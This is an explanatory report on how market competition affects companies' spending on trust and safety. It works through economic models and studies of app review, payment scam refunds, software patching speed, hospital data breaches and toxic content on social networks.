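# Does market competition raise or lower investment in trust and safety?

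## What trust and safety investment is and how competition can affect it

Trust and safety is the work a company does to stop people using its service to defraud, harass, exploit or endanger others. Social networks, app stores, payment firms, online marketplaces and AI developers all do it. It costs them revenue as well as salaries, since a company that turns away a fraudulent advertiser also loses the advertiser's money. Whether competition leads companies to do more or less of this work is an open question. Customers who can leave may force a company to protect them. But competition may also lead a company to cut work that brings in no revenue, or to accept customers that a stricter rival has refused. The question now applies to AI too, where a handful of companies build the most capable models and each decides how much to spend on preventing misuse.

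### What the teams do

Most trust and safety work on a social network is moderation, which means finding, removing, demoting or labelling content or accounts that break the service's rules. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives the example of an account hijacker who logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with any one of these actions, but an automated system detected the theft by considering them together.

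An app store inspects software before customers can download it, and has to keep monitoring it because a developer can submit a harmless calculator, then alter it after approval to commit financial fraud. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company removed nearly 59,000 apps for this kind of bait-and-switch in 2025. It reviewed 9.1 million submissions that year and rejected more than 2 million.

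Payment services look for stolen cards, fake accounts and fraudulent transfers, and their failures appear as losses in their financial reports. PayPal (2026) reported transaction losses of $323 million for the second quarter of 2026, or 0.07% of the money that moved through its platform. On marketplaces, the typical problem is counterfeit goods. Amazon's *Our Impact* says the company's automated controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to report them, but that percentage excludes counterfeits that nobody suspected.

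AI developers use refusals, filters, account checks, restricted access and other misuse controls to stop people using a model for harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, whose operators posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia. They typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI itself reported this case, and it chooses which cases to publish.

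### Four forms of investment

Staff and tools are the form of trust and safety investment that appears in a budget. In 2024, Amazon spent more than $1 billion and employed thousands of people to protect against counterfeits, fraud and other abuse.

A company also invests when it gives up revenue by refusing content or customers. Outsiders seldom see how much it gives up, but Reuters obtained internal Meta documents with figures and reported them in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam advertisements. The $135 million was about 4% of that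 income, and it also had to cover revenue lost when Meta blocked honest advertisers by mistake. Meta's spokesman said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, hiring more investigators would have achieved little, because they could not have acted on what they found.

Delay before launch is harder to observe. A company that spends another month testing a product loses a month of sales, and some customers will choose a rival in the meantime and stay with it. The cost of the delay therefore depends on how close its rivals are, so competition affects delay more directly than it affects any other form of investment.

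The fourth form is compensation to victims. In what British regulators call an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. Before refunds became mandatory in October 2024, the 14 largest banking groups returned 60% of the money their customers lost this way, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Danske Bank refunded 24% and Nationwide 85%. The new rule splits the cost equally between the firms that send and receive the payment.

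Refunding victims moves the loss to firms that can help prevent further fraud, though the refund itself prevents none. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator, estimated that it reduced losses by £73 million a year and found no evidence that it had driven firms out of the market. The firms with the most fraud improved the most. The regulator takes this as a sign that the incentive works, but firms with unusually bad records tend to move back towards the average anyway.

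### Inputs and outcomes

Budgets and headcount are inputs to trust and safety, while the outcomes that matter include the share of views that go to rule-breaking content (its "prevalence"), losses to fraud, and the time a company takes to respond to a report. Inputs and outcomes sometimes move together. Meta calculated that 19% of its 2024 advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says the team was always temporary. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies at around the same time, so the loss of staff may not account for the whole rebound.

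But outcomes often change for reasons that have little to do with effort. For example, technology can replace labour. Meta plans to rely less on outside moderation contractors, and reports that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the systems perform as well in general use, headcount will fall while detection improves.

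Outside events can also change how much harmful content appears on a platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook, from about 0.15% of views in late 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, to "real world events". Changes in measurement can affect the reported figures as well. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram to new training for the reviewers who label the samples.

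Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, would not have counted as violations no matter how many people saw them.

Financial losses and response times have similar weaknesses as measures. PayPal's transaction losses fell by 16% in a year partly because it recovered more money, which does not mean there were fewer frauds. A company can also answer reports quickly by rejecting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

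### Four meanings of "more competition"

The simplest meaning of more competition is a larger number of firms. Another is lower concentration, which means that a few firms hold less of the market. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. A market split 70/20/10 has an index of 70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. A market split into four equal shares has an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. A market can have more firms than another and still be more concentrated. Four firms with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give an index of 9,412, far above the 5,400 for the three-firm market.

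Neither number measures contestability, which is how easily a rival can enter and take customers from the leading firm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Facebook's dominance could end with little warning once a more appealing entrant attracted enough users. Cato is defending the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and says small entrants could not afford the lawyers and moderators they would need without it. On this view, a firm with a 70% share may still face real competitive pressure.

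Social networks are hard to leave because they have strong network effects, meaning that the service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. These effects raise the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or contacts by moving to a rival, because someone who leaves alone leaves their friends behind. Multi-homing, the use of several rival services at once, reduces the problem because a person who already has an account elsewhere can shift attention gradually. Lefouili and Madio (2022) point out in *The economics of platform liability* that where users keep to one service and switching costs are high, the threat to leave may not be credible even if the competing platforms are similar in size. A market of four equal networks could therefore put very little pressure on any of them, even though its concentration score of 2,500 looks reassuring.

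### How a firm chooses its level of safety

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep these effects apart. Suppose that a firm chooses a level of safety *s*. Then

profit = *r*(*s*) × *n*(*s*, rivals' *s*) − *p* × *H*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

Here *r* is revenue per user and *n* is the number of users, which depends on the firm's own safety level and on its rivals'. *H* is the harm people do through the service, *p* is the share of that harm the firm must pay for, and *C* is the cost of safety, including staff and tools. Refusing an advertiser lowers *r*, refusing a customer lowers *n*, and delaying a launch postpones all the revenue. A duty to compensate victims raises *p*.

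Some of the harm the firm does not pay for falls on its own users, who may leave, so it still affects the firm through *n*. The rest is an externality, which falls on outsiders and which neither the firm nor its users take into account. The size of this externality varies a good deal between services. Lefouili and Madio contrast a niche network of political extremists, where most of the damage from hate speech falls on outsiders, with a very large marketplace, where trademark infringement mainly hurts brands and shoppers who already use the site. Competition for users gives the extremist network no reason to protect outsiders.

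Competition changes the revenue term in two ways. Users who have alternatives respond more strongly to safety, so the number of users, *n*, changes more when *s* changes. Rivals also push down prices, or the amount of advertising that users will tolerate, so revenue per user, *r*, falls.

Competition can lower what a firm earns per user while raising the number of users a safety measure wins, and these effects can offset each other. In a hypothetical example, a firm is considering a safety measure that costs $200,000. Without close rivals, it earns $10 per user and the measure would attract 10,000 more users, worth $100,000, so the firm doesn't adopt it. With close rivals, revenue falls to $6 per user, but the measure wins 50,000 users who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They bring in $300,000, so the firm adopts it. If fiercer competition cuts revenue to $3 per user, the same 50,000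 users bring in only $150,000, which is less than the measure costs.

This assumes that users like the measure. If 50,000 of them would leave because of it, stronger competition only makes safety more expensive. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether the people who choose the service prefer stricter or laxer services, and their preferences differ. Some shoppers knowingly buy cheap imitations of branded shoes, and some harmful content holds people's attention.

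Two experiments on Twitter suggest that targets of abuse respond to moderation, but the average user may care little about it. The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán describes both in ProMarket. In the first, he collected 6,000 hateful tweets and reported a random half to the company. When a tweet was a reply to another user, reporting it increased the time the attacked user spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%. He found no change in the activity of the users who posted the tweets. In the second, he told half of a group of 3,000 users that Twitter moderated little and the other half that it moderated more. Both halves valued the service at about $33 a week. The experiments estimate causal effects on users of a single platform, and neither varied the amount of competition.

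### Why comparing large firms with small ones proves little

Comparing the safety records of dominant companies with those of their smaller rivals is an unreliable way to judge how competition affects safety. In Britain in 2024, up to October, payment firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of the money lost to push payment scams while handling 19% of consumer payments by value, a little over twice the rate of the large groups. But only the large groups had to submit data, so the figures for the small firms come from their bigger competitors, and the small and large firms sometimes disagreed about which payments were scams. The large groups also differ widely among themselves. AIB's customers lost £14 to scams for every £1 million they sent, while Metro Bank's lost £377.

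The large firm looks worse on payment scams. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the figure for all other social platforms combined. That could be because Meta's controls are lax or because fraudsters go where there are more users.

Large firms also file more reports. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the last quarter of 2025, whereas Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. The services and their numbers of users differ too much to judge from these figures which company tries harder. Regulation also varies with size, since European law places additional duties on very large platforms. A company may also have grown large because people trusted it, in which case its size may be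 a result of investment in trust and safety rather than a cause.

Better evidence would come from an event that changed the competition facing some firms but not others, such as a merger, a new entrant or a rule that made switching easier. Researchers could then compare the two groups before and after. But when one firm tightens its controls, some of the abuse moves to services with weaker rules, which is known as displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers seldom confine themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If the services with weaker rules are the comparison group, their records worsen as the stricter firm's improves, and the study will overstate how much harm the stricter controls prevented.

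## When customers notice safety and can switch

A company has a direct financial reason to make its service safer if customers can tell when the service is unsafe and can switch to a competitor. A shopper who receives a counterfeit handbag can use a different marketplace next time, and the first marketplace loses the profit on everything that shopper would have bought there. This is the main argument for expecting competition to raise safety. Its strength depends on how many customers would switch and how much profit each of them brings.

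### The Dorfman-Steiner rule

The economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner combined these two quantities in a 1954 paper on advertising and product quality, and their rule works for safety as well. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on safety, *n*(*x*) the number of customers it has at that level of spending, *r* the revenue per customer and *c* the direct cost of serving one. Leaving aside any damages the firm must pay,

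profit = (*r* − *c*) × *n*(*x*) − *x*

The firm does best to keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar of profit. If *n*′(*x*) is the number of customers that an extra dollar wins, it stops where

(*r* − *c*) × *n*′(*x*) = 1

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by total revenue, *r* × *n*, gives

*x* / (*r* × *n*) = [(*r* − *c*) / *r*] × [*x* × *n*′(*x*) / *n*]

The left-hand side is safety spending as a share of revenue. The first bracket on the right is the margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The second is the elasticity of demand with respect to safety spending, the percentage by which the number of customers grows when that spending grows by 1%.

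Suppose the margin is 60% and the elasticity is 0.05. The firm spends 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of its revenue on safety. Then new rivals cut the margin to 30%. If customers can now compare services and move easily, the elasticity might rise to 0.15, and the firm spends 4.5%. If it rises only to 0.08, the firm spends 2.4%. Since the margin has halved, the elasticity must double to 0.10 to keep safety spending at 3% of revenue.

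A firm can spend a larger share of its revenue on safety and still spend less money. Suppose it charges $100 and each customer costs $40 to serve, so it spends $3 per customer on safety. If a price war cuts the margin to 30%, the price falls to about $57, and 4.5% of that is only $2.57. Spending would stay at $3 per customer only if the elasticity rose to 0.175, three and a half times its original value. Price competition therefore raises safety spending per customer only if it makes customers much more sensitive to safety.

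Where prices are fixed, competition mainly affects how much demand responds to quality. American hospitals treating patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, are close to this case. Colla, Bynum and colleagues (2018) write in *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population* that theory suggests hospitals should compete on the quality of care for conditions that have both a good margin and responsive demand. Heart attacks are profitable to treat, but demand responds very little to quality because an ambulance usually takes the patient to the nearest hospital. Even a hospital with ten competitors would gain few heart attack patients by treating them better. The same problem arises in trust and safety whenever people choose a service without weighing the harm it may do them.

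### Which customers the firm listens to

The elasticity depends only on customers who might come or go. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence showed why this can lead a monopolist to choose the wrong level of quality. The monopolist can raise its price by no more than the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, but the benefit to society depends on what it is worth to the average customer.

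For example, a marketplace with 1,000 customers might consider a $4,000 identity check for sellers. The check is worth $6 to the average customer, or $6,000 in total, but the customers closest to leaving are occasional shoppers who value it at $2. The marketplace can charge each customer only $2 more without losing the occasional shoppers. That would bring in $2,000, so it rejects the check. The marketplace might instead overspend if the customers closest to leaving had recently been defrauded and valued the check at $10. It would then be willing to spend up to $10,000 on a check worth $6,000.

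Competition changes which customers are closest to leaving. Under a monopoly, they are the ones who barely need the service. A shop that takes all its payments by card would never give up cards, so a monopoly card processor can ignore what the shop thinks of its fraud controls. Once a second processor enters the market, that shop can switch. Competition should then make the first processor more careful if heavy users lose more to fraud than light users do, but less careful if the customers whom rivals can most easily attract want weaker checks.

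### Reputation and the profits that sustain it

In the discussion so far, customers have known how safe the service is. Usually they find out afterwards, when an account is stolen or a parcel turns out to contain a fake. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm may still keep its promises if the profits a good reputation brings over the years are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

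The condition is simple to derive. Let *h* be the cost of serving a customer carefully and *l* the lower cost of serving one carelessly. A firm that cheats saves *h* − *l* per customer now and, once customers find out, loses them all. A firm that stays honest earns the price minus *h* in every later period. If a dollar of profit next period is worth *d* dollars today, those future profits are worth *d* / (1 − *d*) × (price − *h*). Honesty pays as long as this is at least *h* − *l*, which means that

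price ≥ *h* + [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × (*h* − *l*)

The amount above *h* is a premium that customers pay to keep the firm from cheating. If careful service costs $10, careless service costs $8 and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the premium is 22 cents when customers discover cheating within a year. If discovery takes five years, *d* falls to about 0.59 and the premium rises to $1.39. Reputation therefore protects customers only weakly against failures that take a long time to discover.

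Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out that customers must also know a firm's production costs to judge whether its price is high enough to keep it honest. Another difficulty is that a permanent premium should attract new firms until it disappears. Klein and Leffler answered that firms invest in assets they cannot resell, such as a brand built by advertising (Orosel 2011). The premium then pays for the brand, and a new firm would have to build its own.

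Kranton (2003) argues in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that existing competitors can destroy the premium even if nobody enters. In the model, a firm earns a premium on each customer, so it offers a one-period discount to attract more of them. Customers have no reason to distrust the offer, because the saving from cheating, *h* − *l*, is the same at any price, and the discount doesn't reduce the future profits that keep the firm honest. The discount succeeds, and every firm has the same incentive to offer one, so there is no stable arrangement in which firms charge the premium and provide high quality.

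A discount erodes the premium only if the new customers stay. A firm that expected to lose them next period would do better to cheat them now. Customers who foresee this refuse the discount, and the premium survives. In this model, switching costs therefore make the price cut that undermines quality more tempting, because they make a gain in market share last.

Earlier models ruled out the problem by assumption. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm could sell as much as it wanted at the going price, so it had no reason to cut its price. The economist Carl Shapiro assumed that customers would distrust any entrant that charged less, and conceded that this distrust was not fully rational. Kranton concludes that professional associations which limit entry and punish poor work may protect quality, though they may also keep prices high. Kranton's paper shows only that competition can ruin quality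 under certain conditions, not how often it does.

A recent model of computer security is more favourable to competition. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) describes two digital ecosystems whose owners choose how strongly to defend them, while users choose which to join and hackers choose which to attack. Users join an ecosystem to reach its other users, and a successful attack cuts off that benefit, so better defences win market share. When one owner strengthens its defences, the other gains by doing the same.

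But as a safer ecosystem gains market share, it becomes a more attractive target because hackers can reach more victims at once. Under some conditions, the extra attacks offset part of the improvement in safety. A firm that invests heavily could then suffer more attacks than a careless rival with few users.

### Software patches

When someone reports a software flaw that attackers could exploit, the vendor has to write a patch. Researchers can often date both the report and the patch, so patching time is one of the few measures of safety effort they can compare across companies. The findings from the two main lines of research conflict on how competition affects patching time.

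In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that affected products from several vendors, some competing for the same customers and others selling in different markets. Vendors responded both to their rivals and to vendors in other markets. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, but in an earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers could compare rival vendors and penalise the slow ones. The threat of disclosure brought it forward by about another 24 days, because the first vendor to patch reveals the flaw and attackers can then use it against everyone who has not yet patched.

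These are correlations, since flaws were not randomly assigned to vendors. A flaw in many products is likely to attract more attention from the press and security researchers, which could make vendors respond faster even if they had no competitors. Comparing rivals with non-rivals helps separate this effect from competition, because vendors in different markets face the same publicity but don't compete for customers. The larger estimate for rivals therefore somewhat supports the idea that vendors fear losing business.

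The 2005 version also found that a vendor with 10% higher sales of the product released its patch about 2.5 days earlier. A patch costs much the same to write however many customers it protects, so a large vendor benefits more from the same spending. This counts against competition, because splitting the same customers among more vendors gives each one less reason to release a patch quickly.

That scale effect may explain why Jo (2024) found the opposite for web browsers in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*. Using patches released from 2009 to 2018, Jo found that browser makers responded faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit weakened when the maker was too dominant.

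*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017), an earlier draft, models how this can happen. Browsers are free, and their makers earn a fixed amount per user, mainly from search advertising. Everyone needs a browser, so better security wins users from rivals but brings in no new ones. Each maker's share of the users willing to switch equals its share of all the security provided. A monopolist in this model spends nothing on security because it has no rivals to take users from.

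With two equal firms and no permanently loyal users, Jo's equations imply that each firm spends 25% of its revenue on security. The figure is 33% with three firms and 37.5% with four. The Dorfman-Steiner rule gives the same percentages, because users respond more strongly as the number of rivals grows. But each firm's revenue shrinks as more firms split the market, so its security spending falls from 12.5% of total market revenue with two firms to 11.1% with three and 9.4% with four. The industry spends more, yet each browser is less secure, because one company's security work doesn't protect another company's users.

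Loyal users weaken the incentive further. If half the users would never switch, security spending halves. Jo uses this to explain why a dominant firm might be slow, although in the model's equilibrium every firm chooses the same level of security. The model therefore explains why a market with many loyal users would be less secure, but not why the leader would be slower than its rivals.

The draft's data cover 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which a maker learned of a flaw and patched it, taking 100 days on average. The market had four to eight browsers with more than 0.5% of users. Having one fewer competitor was associated with a patch about five days sooner. When Jo measured concentration by the Herfindahl index instead, a 1,000-point rise on the 10,000-point scale was associated with a patch 8.5 to 11.4 days sooner, depending on the statistical method. Fewer rivals were associated with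 a smaller gain in patching speed for makers with more than 40% or 50% of the market, but this difference was statistically significant under only one of the two methods.

This evidence is also correlational and comes from a single market over ten years. The number of browsers changed gradually while attitudes to security and the makers' own procedures were also changing, and a simple time trend may not separate these influences. About three quarters of the cases concern Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so much of the apparent effect of concentration could be due to a change at Microsoft.

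Patching time is only part of security. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor that can release a product early and patch it later. In their model, a monopolist releases later than is best for society, with fewer bugs. Under competition, the firm whose product customers value more releases earlier, with more bugs, and spends more on patching. In such a market, fast patches would be a sign of rushed products as well as good service. Customers also have to install the patch. Microsoft issued one in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited that May, but the attack still disrupted hospitals in England.

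### Hospitals and patient data

Hospital data security is a harder test for competition, because patients can't inspect a hospital's computer systems before choosing it. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) compared 380 local American hospital markets using about 200 data breaches reported between 2006 and 2011. More concentrated markets had fewer breaches. An extra 100 points on the Herfindahl index of market concentration was associated with 5% fewer breaches, and they estimated that a market with four equal-sized hospitals would have about 25% fewer than one with five.

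They explain this by extending the Dorfman-Steiner rule to a firm that spends on several kinds of quality, each with its own elasticity. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a margin of 60%, an elasticity of 0.10 for comfortable rooms and an elasticity of 0.02 for data security. It spends 6% of revenue on rooms and 1.2% on security. Competition then cuts the margin to 30%. Patients now compare rooms much more closely, so the elasticity for rooms rises to 0.40. They still know little about data security, so its elasticity rises only to 0.03. The hospital now spends 12% of revenue on rooms and 0.9% on security, so competition has raised overall quality but reduced safety.

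Gaynor and colleagues found some signs of this shift. Hospitals in more competitive markets were more likely to have a residency programme or an affiliation with a medical school, both of which patients can see. But large cities tend to have both medical schools and many hospitals, and adjusting for population may not fully account for this.

A more serious problem with the main result is that the authors counted breaches per market and adjusted for the number of hospital beds and residents, but not for the number of hospitals. Going from five hospitals to four removes 20% of the organisations that could report a breach. If every hospital had the same chance of reporting one, breaches would fall by 20% with no change in security, which is most of the 25% fall that the authors calculate. Larger hospitals report more breaches, so having fewer hospitals would explain less than that, but it could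 still explain a good part of the result.

Comparing individual hospitals avoids this difficulty but yields much weaker evidence. In a sample of up to 4,040 hospitals, those in concentrated markets again had lower odds of a breach, but the result was statistically significant only in the version with the fewest controls. The study gives reason to doubt that competition improves data security, but does not establish that competition harms it.

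Patients appear to avoid hospitals that have had breaches when they can go elsewhere. Kwon (2015) matched breached hospitals with similar unbreached ones and compared how their patient numbers changed. Breaches had no short-term effect, but over three years they reduced patient visits, only in competitive markets. This design comes closer to a causal estimate than comparing different cities does, though breached hospitals may have had other problems at the same time.

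If patients leave only over several years, the threat of losing them does little to change this year's security budget. A hospital may also try to win them back through advertising. *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) associates a breach with a 64% rise in a hospital's annual advertising spending. This is again a correlation, but it is consistent with hospitals spending on what patients notice.

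### Why the results differ

The studies differ partly because they measure different kinds of competition. Arora and colleagues counted the rivals affected by the same flaw, Jo counted browsers in one market over time, and Gaynor and colleagues compared places. A vendor with many competitors could be the only one affected by a particular flaw. It would then face a lot of competition by Jo's measure but none by Arora's.

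Customers also differ in what they can see. A company that buys business software can read a public warning about a flaw and check whether its supplier has fixed it. Most browser users have little idea how long their browser went unpatched. A hospital patient may first learn of poor security from a letter about a breach. By August 2011, 46 American states required hospitals to notify the people affected, but patients still had no easy way to tell whether another hospital was safer.

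Whether customers pay also matters. When a paying customer leaves, the vendor loses the price of a licence, which can be a strong incentive to invest in safety. But charging customers also makes a price war possible, and a price war reduces the profit per customer. Browser makers charge nothing, so in Jo's model competition does not cut revenue per user, but it weakens each maker's incentive to patch by leaving it with fewer users over whom to spread the cost. Hospitals are a mixed case, since Medicare fixes the price for some patients and not for others.

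Disclosure probably explains the most. When several vendors share a flaw, they all face the same task at once, and the first patch exposes everyone who is late, which customers can see without technical knowledge. Most breaches and browser flaws affect a single organisation, so customers have nothing to compare its response with. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* estimates that publishing a flaw immediately speeds up the patch by almost 29 days. Jo's draft puts the effect of timely disclosure at nearly 50 days, but that figure is probably too high because the programmes that supplied the data often published a flaw once its patch was out, so a quick patch could cause an early disclosure.

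None of these studies changed what customers could see while holding competition constant, so this explanation remains an inference. It suggests that customers can put more pressure on a company when they can compare its failures with its rivals' on the same scale. The British regulator's figures on refunds for payment scams allow this comparison, but Meta's figures on harmful content do not, because a rival network may have different rules.

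## Competition for attention on social media

People can know that a social network is bad for them and still spend hours on it. Most networks are free and earn money from advertising, so their revenue depends on how long users stay. If hostile or frightening posts hold attention, removing them reduces the network's revenue, even when its users would be better off without them. A rival network gives dissatisfied users an alternative, but it also competes for the time of people who keep watching such posts.

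### Rational and naive users

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025) model this conflict in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*. An incumbent and an entrant each choose what share of their content is harmful, meaning content that keeps users on the network longer but leaves them worse off. Users then see both choices and join one network. "Rational" users take the harm into account, while "naive" users ignore it, either because they don't know about it or because they can't resist the content, and are more attracted to a network the more harmful content it shows. After joining, both kinds of user spend the same amount of time on the network and suffer the same harm. The incumbent has an advantage, such as a larger user base or better data, so if both networks show the same share of harmful content, all users prefer the incumbent.

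A numerical example in the paper makes the incentives easier to follow. If *h* is the incumbent's harmful share, from 0 to 1, the example's values imply that each user spends 6 + 2*h* units of time there and gets a true benefit of

10 − 15*h* + *h*²

The benefit is 10 if nothing on the network is harmful and −4 if everything is. Someone who joins no network gets zero. Revenue is proportional to time, so the incumbent earns 6 per user at one extreme and 8 at the other.

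Without a rival, the incumbent can raise the share of harmful content to about 70%, where the benefit to users falls to zero and rational users are about to leave. It then keeps everyone and earns 7.4 per user. Alternatively, it can show only harmful content, lose the rational users and earn 8 from each naive user. This earns more in total only if more than 92.5% of users are naive.

Now suppose an entrant could offer a service that has no harmful content and is worth 3.25 to each user. To keep its rational users, the incumbent must match that value, so it cuts its share of harmful content from 70% to 46%. The naive users would never have left over the harm, but they also get 3.25 because they see the same feed. The entrant's presence makes the incumbent safer even though no users switch.

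The incumbent may instead give up on the rational users and show the naive ones only harmful content. The rational users then move to the entrant, which no longer has to compete for them because they would rather use no network than use the incumbent. The entrant can therefore raise the harmful share of its own content to about 17%, the point at which rational users gain nothing by joining. The rational users end up with a payoff of 0 and the naive ones with −4. Both groups would have been better off if everyone had stayed with the incumbent.

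An incumbent without a rival also leaves its users with nothing, so this is not an argument for monopoly. Users gain from the threat of entry, even though the incumbent holds the whole market with or without it.

### When a stronger rival helps

The incumbent's choice depends on what share of users are naive. In the example, it earns about 6.9 per user by keeping everyone, or 8 per naive user by abandoning the rational users. Keeping everyone is more profitable as long as no more than about 87% of users are naive. Above 92.5%, the incumbent abandons the rational users. In between, both networks vary their harmful shares unpredictably, and users do worse on average than if they had all stayed.

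Regulators often try to help the entrant, for instance by requiring large networks to let their users communicate with people on other networks. Suppose such a rule raises the value of the entrant's harm-free service from 1.25 to 3.25. If 80% of users are naive, the incumbent responds by cutting its harmful share from 61% to 46%, and everyone gains.

If 95% of users are naive, the rule helps nobody. The incumbent shows only harmful content with or without it. The entrant's better service lets it show rational users more harmful content before they quit. The harmful share of the entrant's content therefore rises from 6.5% to about 17%, and rational users gain nothing.

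In between, a small improvement in the entrant can help while a larger one backfires. If 89% of users are naive, the incumbent will cut its harmful share to 56% to keep the rational users, but no further, because below that it would earn more by serving only the naive ones. Once the entrant is so good that keeping the rational users would take a deeper cut, the incumbent sometimes abandons them.

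Removing the incumbent's advantage altogether can lead both networks to show no harmful content. If two equal networks show none, they split the users and each earns half of 6, or 3. A network that showed even slightly more would lose all its rational users, so its best alternative is to show only harmful content and attract every naive user. That would earn it 8 times the naive share of the population. If under 37.5% of users are naive, this is less than 3, and neither network shows harmful content.

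Real users may not meet this condition. Banchio and colleagues cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems, though the 37.5% threshold comes from illustrative values, not data. The networks must also be exactly equal. If the incumbent has even a slight advantage and neither network shows harmful content, everyone joins the incumbent. The entrant then has no users to lose and can win the naive ones by showing harmful content.

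The authors find a similar split when they replace the naive users with people who cannot leave the incumbent, so high switching costs could cause the same problem as naivety. Multi-homing doesn't solve the problem, because no user is better off overall when some people join both networks and spend time on the entrant.

They also say that the result extends to several entrants, but their argument covers only the case in which everyone stays with the incumbent. If two identical entrants competed for the rational users, each would undercut the other's harmful share until both reached zero. The rational users would then do as well as if they had stayed with a threatened incumbent, and only the naive users would be worse off. The model also leaves out harm to people who don't use the network, such as violence that a post incites against them.

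### Does toxic content hold attention?

The model assumes that harmful content keeps people on a network for longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults on desktop computers. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After the first two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks, without telling them.

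A machine-learning program estimated what fraction of human raters would call each piece of text toxic, and the extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.3. This removed about 7% of what the networks would have shown these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

They spent 1.3 fewer minutes per day on Facebook (9.2% less) and 0.6 fewer minutes on YouTube (6.8% less). Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, but they opened it less often. The number of advertisements Facebook offered them fell by 27%, which matters more to the company than the time they spent. On Twitter, the number fell by about 6%, though this estimate is less statistically certain.

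These estimates are causal because the researchers assigned people at random, but the sample consisted of heavy desktop users, most of whom had clicked on a Twitter advertisement. The estimates are also not very precise. When the researchers allowed for similarities in the same person's behaviour across days, the effect on their combined measure of engagement was significant only at the 10% level, though the effect on Facebook alone was stronger.

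The treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes per day on 38 other websites, mostly social networks such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their time on Facebook and YouTube combined fell by about 1.9 minutes. A network that reduces toxic content alone may therefore lose users' time largely to its rivals. If all the networks did so, each might lose less, because users could not switch to a more toxic one. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to expect competing networks to moderate less than a single owner of all of them would.

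Toxic posts are not always harmful in the model's sense, since people may enjoy some of them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts. They found some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked the hateful post even though it made them curious. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount people wanted. The assumption that content can be both engaging and unwelcome has some support for hateful posts, but not for toxic posts in general.

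Kalra (2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian service similar to TikTok. Replacing the recommendation algorithm with randomly chosen posts reduced users' exposure to toxic content by 27% and their use of the service by 35%. Abandoning personalised recommendations can therefore greatly reduce use, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reducing toxicity alone, because a random feed also contains more boring posts.

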